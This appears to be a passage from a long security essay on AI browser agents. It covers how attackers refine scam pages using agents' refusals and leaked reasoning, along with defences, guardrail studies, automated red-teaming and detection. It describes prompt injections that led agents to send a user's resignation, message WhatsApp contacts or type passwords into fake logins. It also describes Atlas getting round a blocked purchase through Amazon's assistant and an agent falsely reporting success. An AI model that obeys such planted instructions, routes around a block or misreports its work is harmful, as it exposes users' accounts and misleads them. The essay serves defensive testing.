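| Commands | Yes | Send the action without the plan or the reasons behind it |
| Screenshots | In part | Capture only the tab in use, cover private fields on the client, restrict and delete stored copies |
| Page outlines | For some tasks | Leave out what the user has typed, unless the task depends on it |
| Visited addresses | Only during a task | Send nothing when the assistant is off |

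Reasoning text is the easiest to cut. Guardio found more of it in the traffic than the panel displayed, and users lose nothing if the vendor stops sending text they never saw. The vendor can decide separately what the panel should display.

The vendor's servers have to send commands to the browser, but they can leave out the labels around them. For example, the stage labels in Comet's reasoning stream could show an attacker how far his page got. The servers could instead send the word "working" at every stage.

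Hiding parts of a screenshot protects privacy but can weaken fraud detection. The client knows where password and card fields are, so it can cover them before it uploads an image. But Comet rejected Guardio's first page based on a screenshot alone, so a vendor that crops or blurs too much may make its agent easier to fool. The vendor should repeat its tests on scam pages as well as on ordinary tasks. The stored screenshots that anyone with the link could open should have required the user's login, and the vendor could delete them when the task ends.

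A small model on the user's machine could read each page and send the vendor only a description, which would keep screenshots of an inbox, for example, off the vendor's servers. But if that model also judged whether the page was a scam, an attacker could run it on his own computer and test as many drafts as he liked without the vendor seeing any of them. The client is a good place to cover card numbers, but the scam check should stay on the backend.

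An attacker who sees the backend request an outline of his page learns that the page has passed the first look. The vendor could hide this by requesting an outline of every page, but it would then collect more of its users' private data. I would limit this to pages that ask for a login or a payment, where the agent should look closely anyway.

If Comet sends visited addresses only so that its panel can suggest summarising the page, it can stop sending them. The client can make that suggestion without revealing the address.

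### What the device owner always learns

Sending less and explaining less can't hide the agent's verdict from the device owner. The client has to receive each command in a form it can carry out, so the owner can always tell whether the agent went on or stopped by whether a command arrives. Running the whole browser on the vendor's servers wouldn't hide the verdict either, because an attacker who runs a phishing page can see whether a password arrives.

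A vendor can still limit how many different outcomes the attacker can tell apart. If each visit has k distinguishable outcomes and the agent always treats the same page the same way, then n visits can separate at most

kⁿ cases.

In the earlier example, any of 120 combinations of changes might be the right one. If the attacker can see only whether the agent stopped or went ahead, he needs at least seven visits to be certain of the combination, because six visits can distinguish only 64 combinations (2⁶) and seven can distinguish 128 (2⁷). If he can also see whether the agent stopped after the screenshot, after the outline or halfway through the form, there are four possible outcomes, and the minimum drops to four visits (4⁴ = 256). These minimums assume he can design each visit to rule out as many combinations as possible. An attacker who can test only one combination at a time needs far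 more visits, as the earlier average of 60.5 shows. Still, the drop from seven to four is a reason to make every refusal look the same from outside, whatever stage it came from.

### Keeping the reasoning on the server

An agent that works in steps needs its earlier reasoning at each new step, so a vendor can't discard it. Model providers have found several ways to keep it available to the model but unreadable to everyone else.

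One way for model providers to send less is to store the model's reasoning on their own servers. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can include the identifier of the previous response in its next request. OpenAI's servers then supply the stored reasoning to the model, so the raw text never leaves them.

For customers who don't want OpenAI to store anything, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation current in November 2026, describes a similar arrangement. Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the software must return unchanged while the model is using tools. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy to reconstruct the reasoning.

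Providers can also return a readable summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and its newer models send none by default. No setting returns the raw reasoning. According to a developer's forum post, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, OpenAI provides summaries only if the software asks for them.

Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but sends short progress updates between steps. In these updates, usually a sentence or two long, the model tells the person watching what it has just found and what it will do next. This would suit an AI browser, but someone has to check what the updates contain. An update like "Opening the login page" is harmless, while "The shop's details look generic, so I'm checking the form" gives an attacker nearly as much information as the full reasoning.

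All these rules cover what a model provider sends to the browser vendor, which still decides what to pass on to its users' machines. A vendor that uses another company's model could forward every summary it receives. One that runs its own model has the raw reasoning and must filter it itself. In both cases the vendor's backend can hold the encrypted copy between steps, so the client doesn't need it.

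Encrypted copies have also had weaknesses. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a blog post from May, reports experiments in which the service rejected every block the author had altered but accepted old, unaltered blocks when he sent them again. He also confirmed that the number of reasoning tokens, or the time the model took, could reveal some information, though he did not consider the results dramatic. Anthropic now describes checks that should make reuse harder. On several recent models, a block fails if the software has changed an earlier part of the conversation, and some models' blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it.

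### How well hidden reasoning stays hidden

If a model can still read its earlier reasoning, an attacker may be able to get it to repeat that text. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested defences against this on three open models, whose real reasoning they could compare with the stolen text. They used 100 questions and counted an attack as successful only if the copy's length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of its tokens matched exactly. The figures are averages over the three models.

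| Defence | Success rate | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | – |
| Removing the retained reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | – |
| Instructing the model not to reveal its reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hiding the number of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hiding all token counts | 12.0% to 15.0% | – |
| Reporting a false number of reasoning tokens | 13.0% to 17.0% | – |

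Removing the reasoning worked completely, but Qu and colleagues consider it impractical because models rely on that reasoning to continue a task. They included it to show the best result any defence could achieve.

An attacker can use the number of reasoning tokens to check whether his copy is complete. Hiding that number alone was a weak defence, since the service still reported the total for billing and the attacker could subtract the parts he could see. Hiding every count worked better. Where the service reported false numbers, they were wrong by up to 10% in the mildest version and by 20% to 30% in the strongest, which worked best. But the attacker in that test did not know that the numbers were false, so the defence may be less effective than the result suggests.

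A plain instruction had the best average result of the practical defences, but its effectiveness varied by model. After adapting, the attacker still succeeded 29% of the time on the DeepSeek model and never on the other two, so a vendor would have to test the instruction on its own model.

OpenAI still reports the exact number of reasoning tokens to developers, who pay for them. An AI browser's client doesn't need this number, so the vendor can stop sending it. If the vendor charges credits for each task based on the work involved, the charge also roughly indicates how long the reasoning was. Showing a monthly total would reveal less than showing a charge after every visit.

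These results probably overstate how well the defences would work against someone tuning a page. Qu and colleagues measured near-exact copying, but a scammer needs only the gist. "It didn't like the login form" would count as a failed copy in their test, but he could still learn from it what to fix. Even removing the reasoning wouldn't prevent this, because the model can look at the page again and produce new reasons. The attacker may only have to ask the agent why it stopped. A rule about what the agent may explain therefore has to cover its answers to follow-up questions as well as its first warning.

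### Stopping without leaving the user stranded

Guardio advises that the agent should stop without explaining exactly why. If a vendor takes this to mean that the agent should say nothing, a user who believes the invoice email may assume that the software has failed, open the page and type in the password by hand.

The refusal should therefore at least say that the page may be a scam and that the user shouldn't log in there either. This tells an attacker almost nothing beyond the verdict, which he already has. Whether the refusal should explain any more than that is still disputed.

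Users have good reasons to want more explanation. Someone whose agent has refused to use a genuine shop needs to know whether to try again, use another address or do the job himself. An agent might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. If it kept declining to buy from one of its maker's competitors without explaining why, users couldn't tell whether it was being cautious.

### An experiment with three kinds of refusal

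*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a refusal can explain when the attacker reads all of it. The study looked at guardrails, here meaning a second model that checks each action an agent proposes, such as a payment, and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. When the guardrail rejects an action, it adds a message to the task record, where the agent, the user and the attacker can all read it.

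In the main setting, the user is honest and the attacker sits between the user and the agent. He can rewrite the user's request and the tools' results before they reach the agent. He also sees which actions went through and what they did, but not the guardrail's private reasoning. The guardrail receives the user's original request through a channel he can't tamper with. In a second setting, the attacker is the user.

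One of their examples shows what is at stake. A user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100 euros, and the attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a new account. The agent proposes a payment with the new amount and the new account, and the guardrail rejects it. It could then send any of three messages:

- A silent guardrail sends a fixed sentence to the effect that the request can't go ahead as it stands. The attacker learns only that it failed, but the agent gives up and the rent stays wrong.
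- An explanatory guardrail states its rule, which is that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent goes looking for a second record, and the attacker forges one.
- A guardrail with learned messages points out which account received the last rent payment, and that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient. The agent corrects the payment. The attacker has no condition that he can meet by making something up.

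In five test runs of a similar rent task, the agent never completed the update after the fixed message but did so four times after a learned one.

Man and colleagues produced the learned messages by having a guardrail and an attacker practise against each other on 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated setting, so that rejecting everything would not look like success. Each side kept written lessons and revised them after seeing what had worked, while the models themselves stayed the same. The guardrail's lessons covered both what to reject and what to say. One lesson about what to say concerns confidential lists, such as a company's approved recipients. The message may state that the recipient in question isn't on the list, but it shouldn't confirm or deny any other name, because an attacker could piece the list together by asking about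 one name after another.

The comparison of the three styles used Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent, the smaller Qwen3-32B as the guardrail, and GLM-5 as the attacker. It used scenarios with an honest user, of which the benchmark has 474. Each scenario ran five times, and a goal counted as reached if any run reached it.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
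|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Silent | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The hand-written rules were sensible. They required the guardrail to name a problem that anyone could check, not reveal how it had detected the problem, and not suggest a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim. The explanations still let attacks through in about 40 more scenarios than giving no explanation did, and they raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack by only 1.5 percentage points. A vendor that only writes a careful policy for its refusals might get a similar result.

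With the learned lessons, attacks succeeded about as often as against the silent guardrail, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks while under attack. But this version had also learned to make better decisions, so the last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the messages.

A second test separates the effect of the messages from that of the decisions. It used the same agent with a stronger guardrail model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and paired the learned decisions with either the fixed message or the learned ones. Switching to the learned messages raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while the attacks' success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%. This is better evidence that a well-chosen explanation can help the user without helping the attacker.

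Training against an attacker who reads the messages seems to have been essential. When Man and colleagues hid the messages from the attacker during training, attacks on the finished guardrail succeeded 39.5% of the time, which was no improvement on the hand-written rules.

The researchers trained each version only once, so the difference of 0.8 points between silence and learned messages is too small to favor either. The rise with hand-written explanations may have more than one cause. On another benchmark, where the attacks are fixed in advance and no attacker reads anything, explanations still raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 2.7%. Perhaps they sometimes help a misled agent find another route to the harmful action.

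### Reasons that a page's author can't fix

The guardrail in this experiment mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. In Guardio's test the user had asked Comet to log in and submit the form, so that check alone would probably not have stopped the login. Catching a fake shop needs a different check, but the agent should probably still explain itself with facts that the attacker can't change.

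"This page looks unprofessional" is therefore a bad reason to give. "You have no earlier orders or saved login at this address" is better, and also more useful to the customer, who can check it and may realise the invoice was never his.

An attacker could get past that check on his own copy by first saving a login for his fake shop. The page would then pass his tests but still fail on a victim's machine, which has no such login. A check that depends on the victim's own history therefore makes tuning a page in private less useful, whether or not the agent explains the check.

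An attacker will always be able to act on some useful reasons. A vendor could immediately warn that the page may be a scam and give those reasons a day later. Each revision in Guardio's loop depended on the objections to the previous version, so three refusals would take three days instead of a few minutes. More accounts would let the attacker try several guesses at once but wouldn't shorten that sequence. I know of no test of this. The delay would annoy a customer who wants to buy something today, but it would take away the speed that made the attack look easy.

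### Misleading the attacker on purpose

A vendor could go further and give the attacker false feedback. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this on chatbots in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to write harmful text it would normally refuse to write, and automated versions revise the request after each refusal. When the model refuses, a second model in their system, ProAct, writes a reply that looks like the harmful answer but contains nothing usable, such as meaningless text in Morse code. A third model checks whether the reply is convincing. The attacking program then counts this reply as a success and stops.

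The researchers tried ProAct on six models with four attack methods and four sets of harmful requests, 96 combinations in all. In the best case, the attack success rate fell from 94% to 0%, and in half of the combinations it ended below 5%. The average fall ranged from 11 percentage points on the model that was already the hardest to attack to 61 on the easiest. The fall was much smaller in other cases. For example, one method that works through a whole conversation still succeeded 69% of the time against a Llama model, down from 79%.

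Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness for ordinary users, but they tested this only with IFEval, a benchmark of how well a model follows instructions such as a required format. These tasks should rarely provoke a refusal, so they would rarely trigger ProAct. The risk is to honest users whose requests the model refuses by mistake. Any refusal on safety grounds triggers ProAct, so these users would receive a convincing fake response and have no way of knowing it was fake.

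Faking success in an AI browser would be worse than giving an unhelpful answer, because the agent would claim to have filed the refund or paid the rent when it had done nothing. Comet did this by mistake in Guardio's last round, and a vendor shouldn't design a browser to do it deliberately.

The deception would also be easy to detect. A program attacking a chatbot has to judge from the text alone whether it succeeded, but a phisher can check whether the password arrived, and on his own copy he knows which password to expect. False reasons for a genuine refusal would be harder for him to detect and might waste some of his attempts, but honest customers would also receive false information about honest shops.

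### What outsiders would no longer see

Guardio and Kaul found the open screenshots and the unwanted address reports by reading Comet's traffic. If vendors make their traffic unreadable, the next fault of this kind may last much longer.

Users of other products already face this frustration. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes trying to see how Anthropic's coding agent had reasoned by opening the logs it had saved on his machine. He found a 600-character encrypted field and no text. Anthropic documents this, but a user like him still can't check whether a summary matches the reasoning behind it.

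Openness also helps users notice a hijacked agent and lets researchers look for doubts that an agent never mentioned. Secrecy gives only partial protection, as the code review experiment showed.

Still, I think the conflict is limited, because researchers and attackers mostly want different data. Researchers looking for privacy faults need what the client sends, while an attacker tuning a page needs what the client receives. A vendor can keep the AI's reasoning on the server and still let device owners read everything that leaves their machines, so Kaul could repeat his test on such a browser. The vendor would have to avoid strict certificate pinning and secret upload formats.

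Outsiders would lose the ability to study the agent's judgement, but giving auditors access could help. For each rejection, the guardrail that Man and colleagues built already writes a public message and a private record of the real reasons. A vendor could keep similar records and open them to approved researchers, but only for the researchers' own test accounts, so that no customer's data is involved. The researchers should be free to publish once the vendor has had a set time to repair a fault. Restricted access may already exist. According to McCanna, getting the full reasoning from Anthropic took an enterprise agreement, though such access would be for large customers rather than auditors.

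An attacker could also apply as a researcher, so the vendor would need to check applicants' identities and record what each researcher does. The private records also need a deletion date, because keeping them indefinitely would give attackers another archive to steal.

The hardest problem is deciding who chooses the auditors. Perplexity could have rejected Kaul and Guardio because of their commercial interests, yet both found real problems. If vendors hide their agents' reasoning, an outside body should decide who can read it.

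## Testing a browser against an attacker who learns from its responses

After moving its agent's reasoning to the server and shortening its refusals, a vendor can test whether an attacker now learns less by running a simulated attacker against the browser before and after the change. The simulated attacker is a program that revises a fake page after every refusal, as Guardio's did, but the test varies how much the program can read. Guardio's single run did not make this comparison, and the published experiments on feedback did not use an AI browser's traffic.

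### One attacker, three conditions

1. Put fake shops on a private server that the public can't reach. Invent the shops' names, so that a page that gets out can't harm a real business. Create test accounts whose passwords appear nowhere else.
2. Define success as something that software can record without interpretation, such as a planted password arriving at the fake shop's server.
3. Give the attacker the same starting pages under three conditions. With verdict only, it learns whether the password arrived. With visible messages, it also gets the text in the side panel and a recording of the screen. With full traffic, it also gets everything an interception proxy can read.
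4. Allow the same number of attempts in each condition, and erase what the attacker has learned before each new run.
5. Have the agent carry out a fixed set of ordinary tasks before and after each change to the browser, including logging in to genuine test shops.
6. Keep every fake page that the agent accepted, and test it again on a fresh account and a newer model.

An outside assessor should get the vendor's written permission first, because dozens of fake login pages from one account look just like the attack.

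The test also needs a limit on tokens, because the token counts in the code review experiment suggest that an equal number of attempts doesn't guarantee equal effort. The ordinary tasks, like the legitimate goals in FORK, are meant to expose an agent that resists attacks only by refusing too much.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often an attacker succeeds. If the attacker fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because an attacker with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

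### Why single-attempt rates mislead

The tester should plot a curve for each condition, showing the share of runs in which at least one attempt has succeeded after one attempt, two attempts and so on. A single percentage can hide most of the risk. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

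If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% in 4 attempts and 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95.4% in 60. A vendor that tried each attack once would report that its agent resists 95% of them, even though an attacker with 60 tries would almost always succeed.

Cutting the chance of success per attempt to 1% still leaves an attacker with a 45.3% chance of succeeding at least once in sixty attempts. The attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance, instead of 14. The cut helps much more if the vendor can stop the attacker before he makes that many attempts.

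Real attempts are not independent. An agent may accept one page nearly every time and another never, so showing it the same page again may add little. An attacker who learns from each refusal also improves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured this at OpenAI with an attacking model. The model succeeded more often when it saw the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made the same number of attempts independently, especially when it had many attempts. The attacks targeted chat conversations, not web pages, and OpenAI's test tool can return details that no outsider gets, such as the probability the target model assigned to each word. A browser test could also include a run of independent attempts to show how much of the attacker's success comes from repeated attempts alone.

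The curve counts a page as soon as it has passed once, which is weak evidence of how well the page would work against victims. In the 5% example, the attacker almost always finds a page that the agent accepted, but that page works on only one visit in twenty. Repeat visits to each saved page, some with differently worded requests, would help distinguish pages that passed by luck from effective ones.

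If a page also works on fresh accounts, Guardio's claim that it works on other users becomes more plausible. If it works only on the original account, the agent may have been relying on that account's history with the shop. If it fails on a newer model, the update helped, but the tester should also let the attacker tune a new page against that model.

### Reading the curves

| Result | Likely meaning | What to change |
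|---|---|---|
| Success is much higher with full traffic than with visible messages | The traffic contains useful reasons that users never see | Keep those reasons on the server |
| Full traffic and visible messages give similar results, well above verdict only | The attacker gets most of what he needs from the refusals | Rewrite the refusals |
| Success is high in all three conditions | The agent is easy to fool even without reasons | Improve its judgement and restrict what it can do |
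| Success is low in all three conditions | The agent is hard to fool, or the simulated attacker is weak | Try the same attacker on an older version with known weaknesses |
| Verdict only starts low but catches up after many attempts | Reasons save the attacker time, but he can manage without them | Detect and limit repeated attempts |

After a vendor moves the reasoning to its servers, the curve for full traffic should fall to roughly the level of the curve for visible messages. If it stays higher, something else in the traffic is helping the attacker, perhaps a stage label or a request for the page's outline. If all three curves fall but the agent also completes fewer ordinary tasks, it may have become more cautious without getting better at recognising scams.

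### OpenAI's internal attacker

Vendors can use the same loop to find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, the company's AI browser at the time. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes. It looked for prompt injections, not convincing fake shops.

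Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser's agent on it and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model could then revise the draft and test it again, repeatedly, within its limits.

This resembles the full-traffic condition. OpenAI does not show these reasoning traces to outsiders, and it calls its own access to them an "asymmetric advantage." The advantage lasts only as long as the reasoning stays private. Perplexity could run the same loop on Comet, but anyone who recorded Comet's traffic as Guardio did would have had some of the same feedback.

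When the attacker found a new class of attack that worked, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it and sent the new version to all Atlas users. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The announcement doesn't give the attacks' success rates before and after the retraining, so it is better evidence that this process finds attacks than that it made the agent safer.

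OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a stronger automated attacker from July 2026, against several defending models that were learning at the same time. It used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers and reliably broke models up to GPT-5.5. Some of those models had already been trained against GPT-Red's predecessors, so an agent that resists one automated attacker may still fail against the next.

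### Simulated pages and real browsers

In October 2026, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues published both the design and the scores of a similar loop in *AdvSim2Real*. They trained a small web agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, inside a "world model", a language model that predicts which page would appear after each action.

In the first stage, another model generated tasks and received the highest reward for those that the agent completed about half the time. In the second, an attacking model could add one misleading notice to a page during each task. It received a reward only if the agent completed the task without the notice and failed with it, so the agent's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks. A browser test also needs to compare results on the same task with and without the attack.

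| Condition | Tasks completed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

Training helped even against the unfamiliar attacker. But the trained agent still failed more than two-thirds of its tasks when Kimi-K3 attacked, even with only one notice allowed per task.

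About two-thirds of the gain against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any attacks. An agent that skipped this stage ended up almost as resistant, but the early gain shows that completion under attack can rise simply because an agent gets better at filling in forms. A tester should therefore also count how often the attacker gets what he wants, which Hashmi and colleagues did not measure.

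All the figures in the table come from a language model that judged simulated pages, and such judgements can be far too generous. The model judged that the untrained agent completed 74.9% of the 150 tasks without any attack. When the researchers moved the tasks to a real browser and checked the submitted forms, the agent completed 25.6%. It reached 44.4% in the real browser after the first stage of training, but the researchers did not test the agent from the second stage there.

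*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, October 2025) describes a framework that runs the whole testing loop inside a browser. It adapts fuzzing, the practice of feeding software many varied inputs to find those it mishandles. Each test page opens in its own isolated tab. If the agent clicks an element it should leave alone, the software records a successful attack, and a language model uses the result to write the next variation. Because the framework counts actions, testers don't have to interpret the agent's words.

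The framework's headline result is much weaker than its design. According to the abstract, even the best AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round. In the body of the paper, however, these figures are called a projection, and the test agent was Cohen's own simulation, so they are not evidence about any browser on the market.

### Atlas since the December update

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the company was moving its browser agent from Atlas, a separate browser, into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, and by October ChatGPT's Chrome extension could act on websites where the user was already signed in. Tests of OpenAI's current defences should therefore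 target these products.

While Atlas was still running, an outside firm, Zenity Labs, got past its defences and made it message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* says the firm chose Atlas as the hardest target it could find, and Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Atlas had the strongest protections of the tools Zenity tested. The attack used hidden instructions in Hebrew, while the safety filters looked for threats in English, so a test should cover several languages.

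Reports conflict on whether OpenAI has fixed this. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, the company said Zenity reported the findings in January, an update earlier in 2026 addressed them, and the stronger protections now cover the ChatGPT app too. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws remained unpatched. Even if OpenAI's account is right, it needed another update soon after announcing the retrained agent in December, so either its internal attacker had missed some flaws or the retraining had not fixed them.

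OpenAI's record is clearer on a separate flaw, which the security firm LayerX used to make six AI browser products leak saved login details. *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report on Comet without acting, and Anthropic's fix to its Chrome extension did not work when LayerX checked it.

### Noticing repeated attempts

The vendor receives every draft of a fake page, so it can look for successive versions of the same page. The methods below are inferred from how the attacker's feedback loop works, not from measurements.

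A run of nearly identical pages is one sign. Software can divide each page's text and structure into short pieces and compare any two pages:

similarity = number of pieces in both pages / number of pieces in either page

If two versions have 200 distinct pieces each and share 180 of them, their similarity is 180 / 220 = 0.82. Two unrelated shops would usually score much lower. The vendor can also look for identical requests sent many times, and for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. The strongest sign may be that the browser accepts a page after refusing several similar ones, as in Guardio's four rounds.

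Simple limits on each account are easy to get around. Suppose the vendor blocks any account after five refusals in a day. An attacker with 20 accounts can make three attempts from each, 60 in total, without reaching the limit. If the vendor instead groups refusals for similar pages, it counts all 60 attempts together, whichever accounts they came from.

The attacker can make detection harder by moving the page to new addresses, spreading the attempts over weeks, or changing parts of the page that don't affect the agent's decision, but these tricks also slow him down. If he changes many things at once, he has more trouble telling which change made the difference, especially if he sees only the verdict.

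Honest customers can produce similar patterns. A web developer might spend an afternoon using the agent to test a login page, and thousands of people might visit the same shop. The vendor should therefore investigate an alarm before suspending anyone. Suspending an attacker at once also gives him feedback about which behavior was detected. The vendor could instead apply a stricter check to similar pages for all users, which protects his intended victims. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its whole service and feeds the techniques it finds into its internal loop.

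A series of drafts is harder to detect if the client hides most of each page or the backend deletes every upload immediately, because the vendor needs the pages' content to compare them. The client could instead send a fingerprint, a short code calculated from each page, but the attacker controls his client and could send a false one.

A better compromise is for the backend to calculate the fingerprint from the page the agent is already reading, then delete the page and keep only the fingerprint for a few weeks. Unlike an ordinary checksum, the fingerprint has to change only slightly when the page changes slightly. The vendor could keep fingerprints only for pages that the agent refused or that asked for a login or payment, which would leave out much of its users' private browsing.

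The tester can also use the same simulated attacker to test detection, by switching on the alarms and counting how many attempts the attacker makes before one goes off. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, stopping the attacker after four attempts still leaves an 18.5% chance that one succeeds. An alarm that goes off only after sixty attempts is almost useless, because the chance by then is about 95%.

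### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

Some protections should not depend on the agent's judgement. In August, *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web pages could persuade agents to log in during tasks that didn't require it. It used 1,175 ordinary tasks and copies of 80 real pages, and gave the agents invented personal details.

When the agent software Browser-Use was tested with four models, the agents entered the fake login process in 93% of attempts on average and typed in the details in 86%. With each model, the agent typed the details into every page at least once within nine attempts.

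These rates are far above the 2% in *ScamWorld*, but the LoginTrap researchers had refined the wording for each page in advance.

An agent can also leak less because it fails to finish tasks, rather than because it is cautious. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked the details less often than the other two models, but they too entered the fake login process at high rates. They more often left the form unfinished, stopped early or went back to the original task. An agent that became better at finishing tasks could therefore leak more.

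Guo and colleagues also tried putting defences in the task instructions and the agent's standing instructions, and adding a check on the agent's actions. These measures reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

The agents in this study had the details in their instructions and could type them anywhere. It is safer not to give the agent the password. A password manager can store each password with its site's address and fill it in only there. Passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, also work only on the site they were created for, and an attacker can't get past these address checks by rewriting his page.

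This still leaves gaps. A user can paste a password into the chat or override the password manager, and card numbers usually aren't tied to one shop. Filling in passwords automatically can also expose them without any action by the user, as earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found. The password manager should therefore fill in a password only after the user, not the agent, approves.

A second limit is that OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This works best when the action has nothing to do with what the user wanted. A user who asked for a newsletter subscription would probably be surprised by a request to message every WhatsApp contact, but someone who believes a fake invoice is likely to approve the login.

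The confirmation should therefore show facts that the browser itself has checked, such as the site's address and whether the user has a saved login there, and not only the agent's description of the shop. It should also cover indirect ways of reaching the same result. Gulf News reports that when OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, Zenity had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed the purchase.

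The third limit is to use the agent while logged out of websites, which OpenAI recommends whenever a task doesn't need an account. A hijacked agent then can't read the user's email or order from a saved account, but it can still leak a password the user supplied for the task.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further. It blocks outgoing requests that could carry stolen data, using fixed rules that a manipulated model can't override, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. It also turns off shopping agents and actions that change data in connected services, so it is better suited to people who handle sensitive data than to someone who wants help with a refund.

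These limits are easier to test than the agent's judgement. The tester can replace the agent with a script that follows every instruction on a fake page, then have it try to send the planted password, make a purchase and message a contact. A fixed limit should stop the script every time, so a single success means the limit has a fault the vendor needs to fix.
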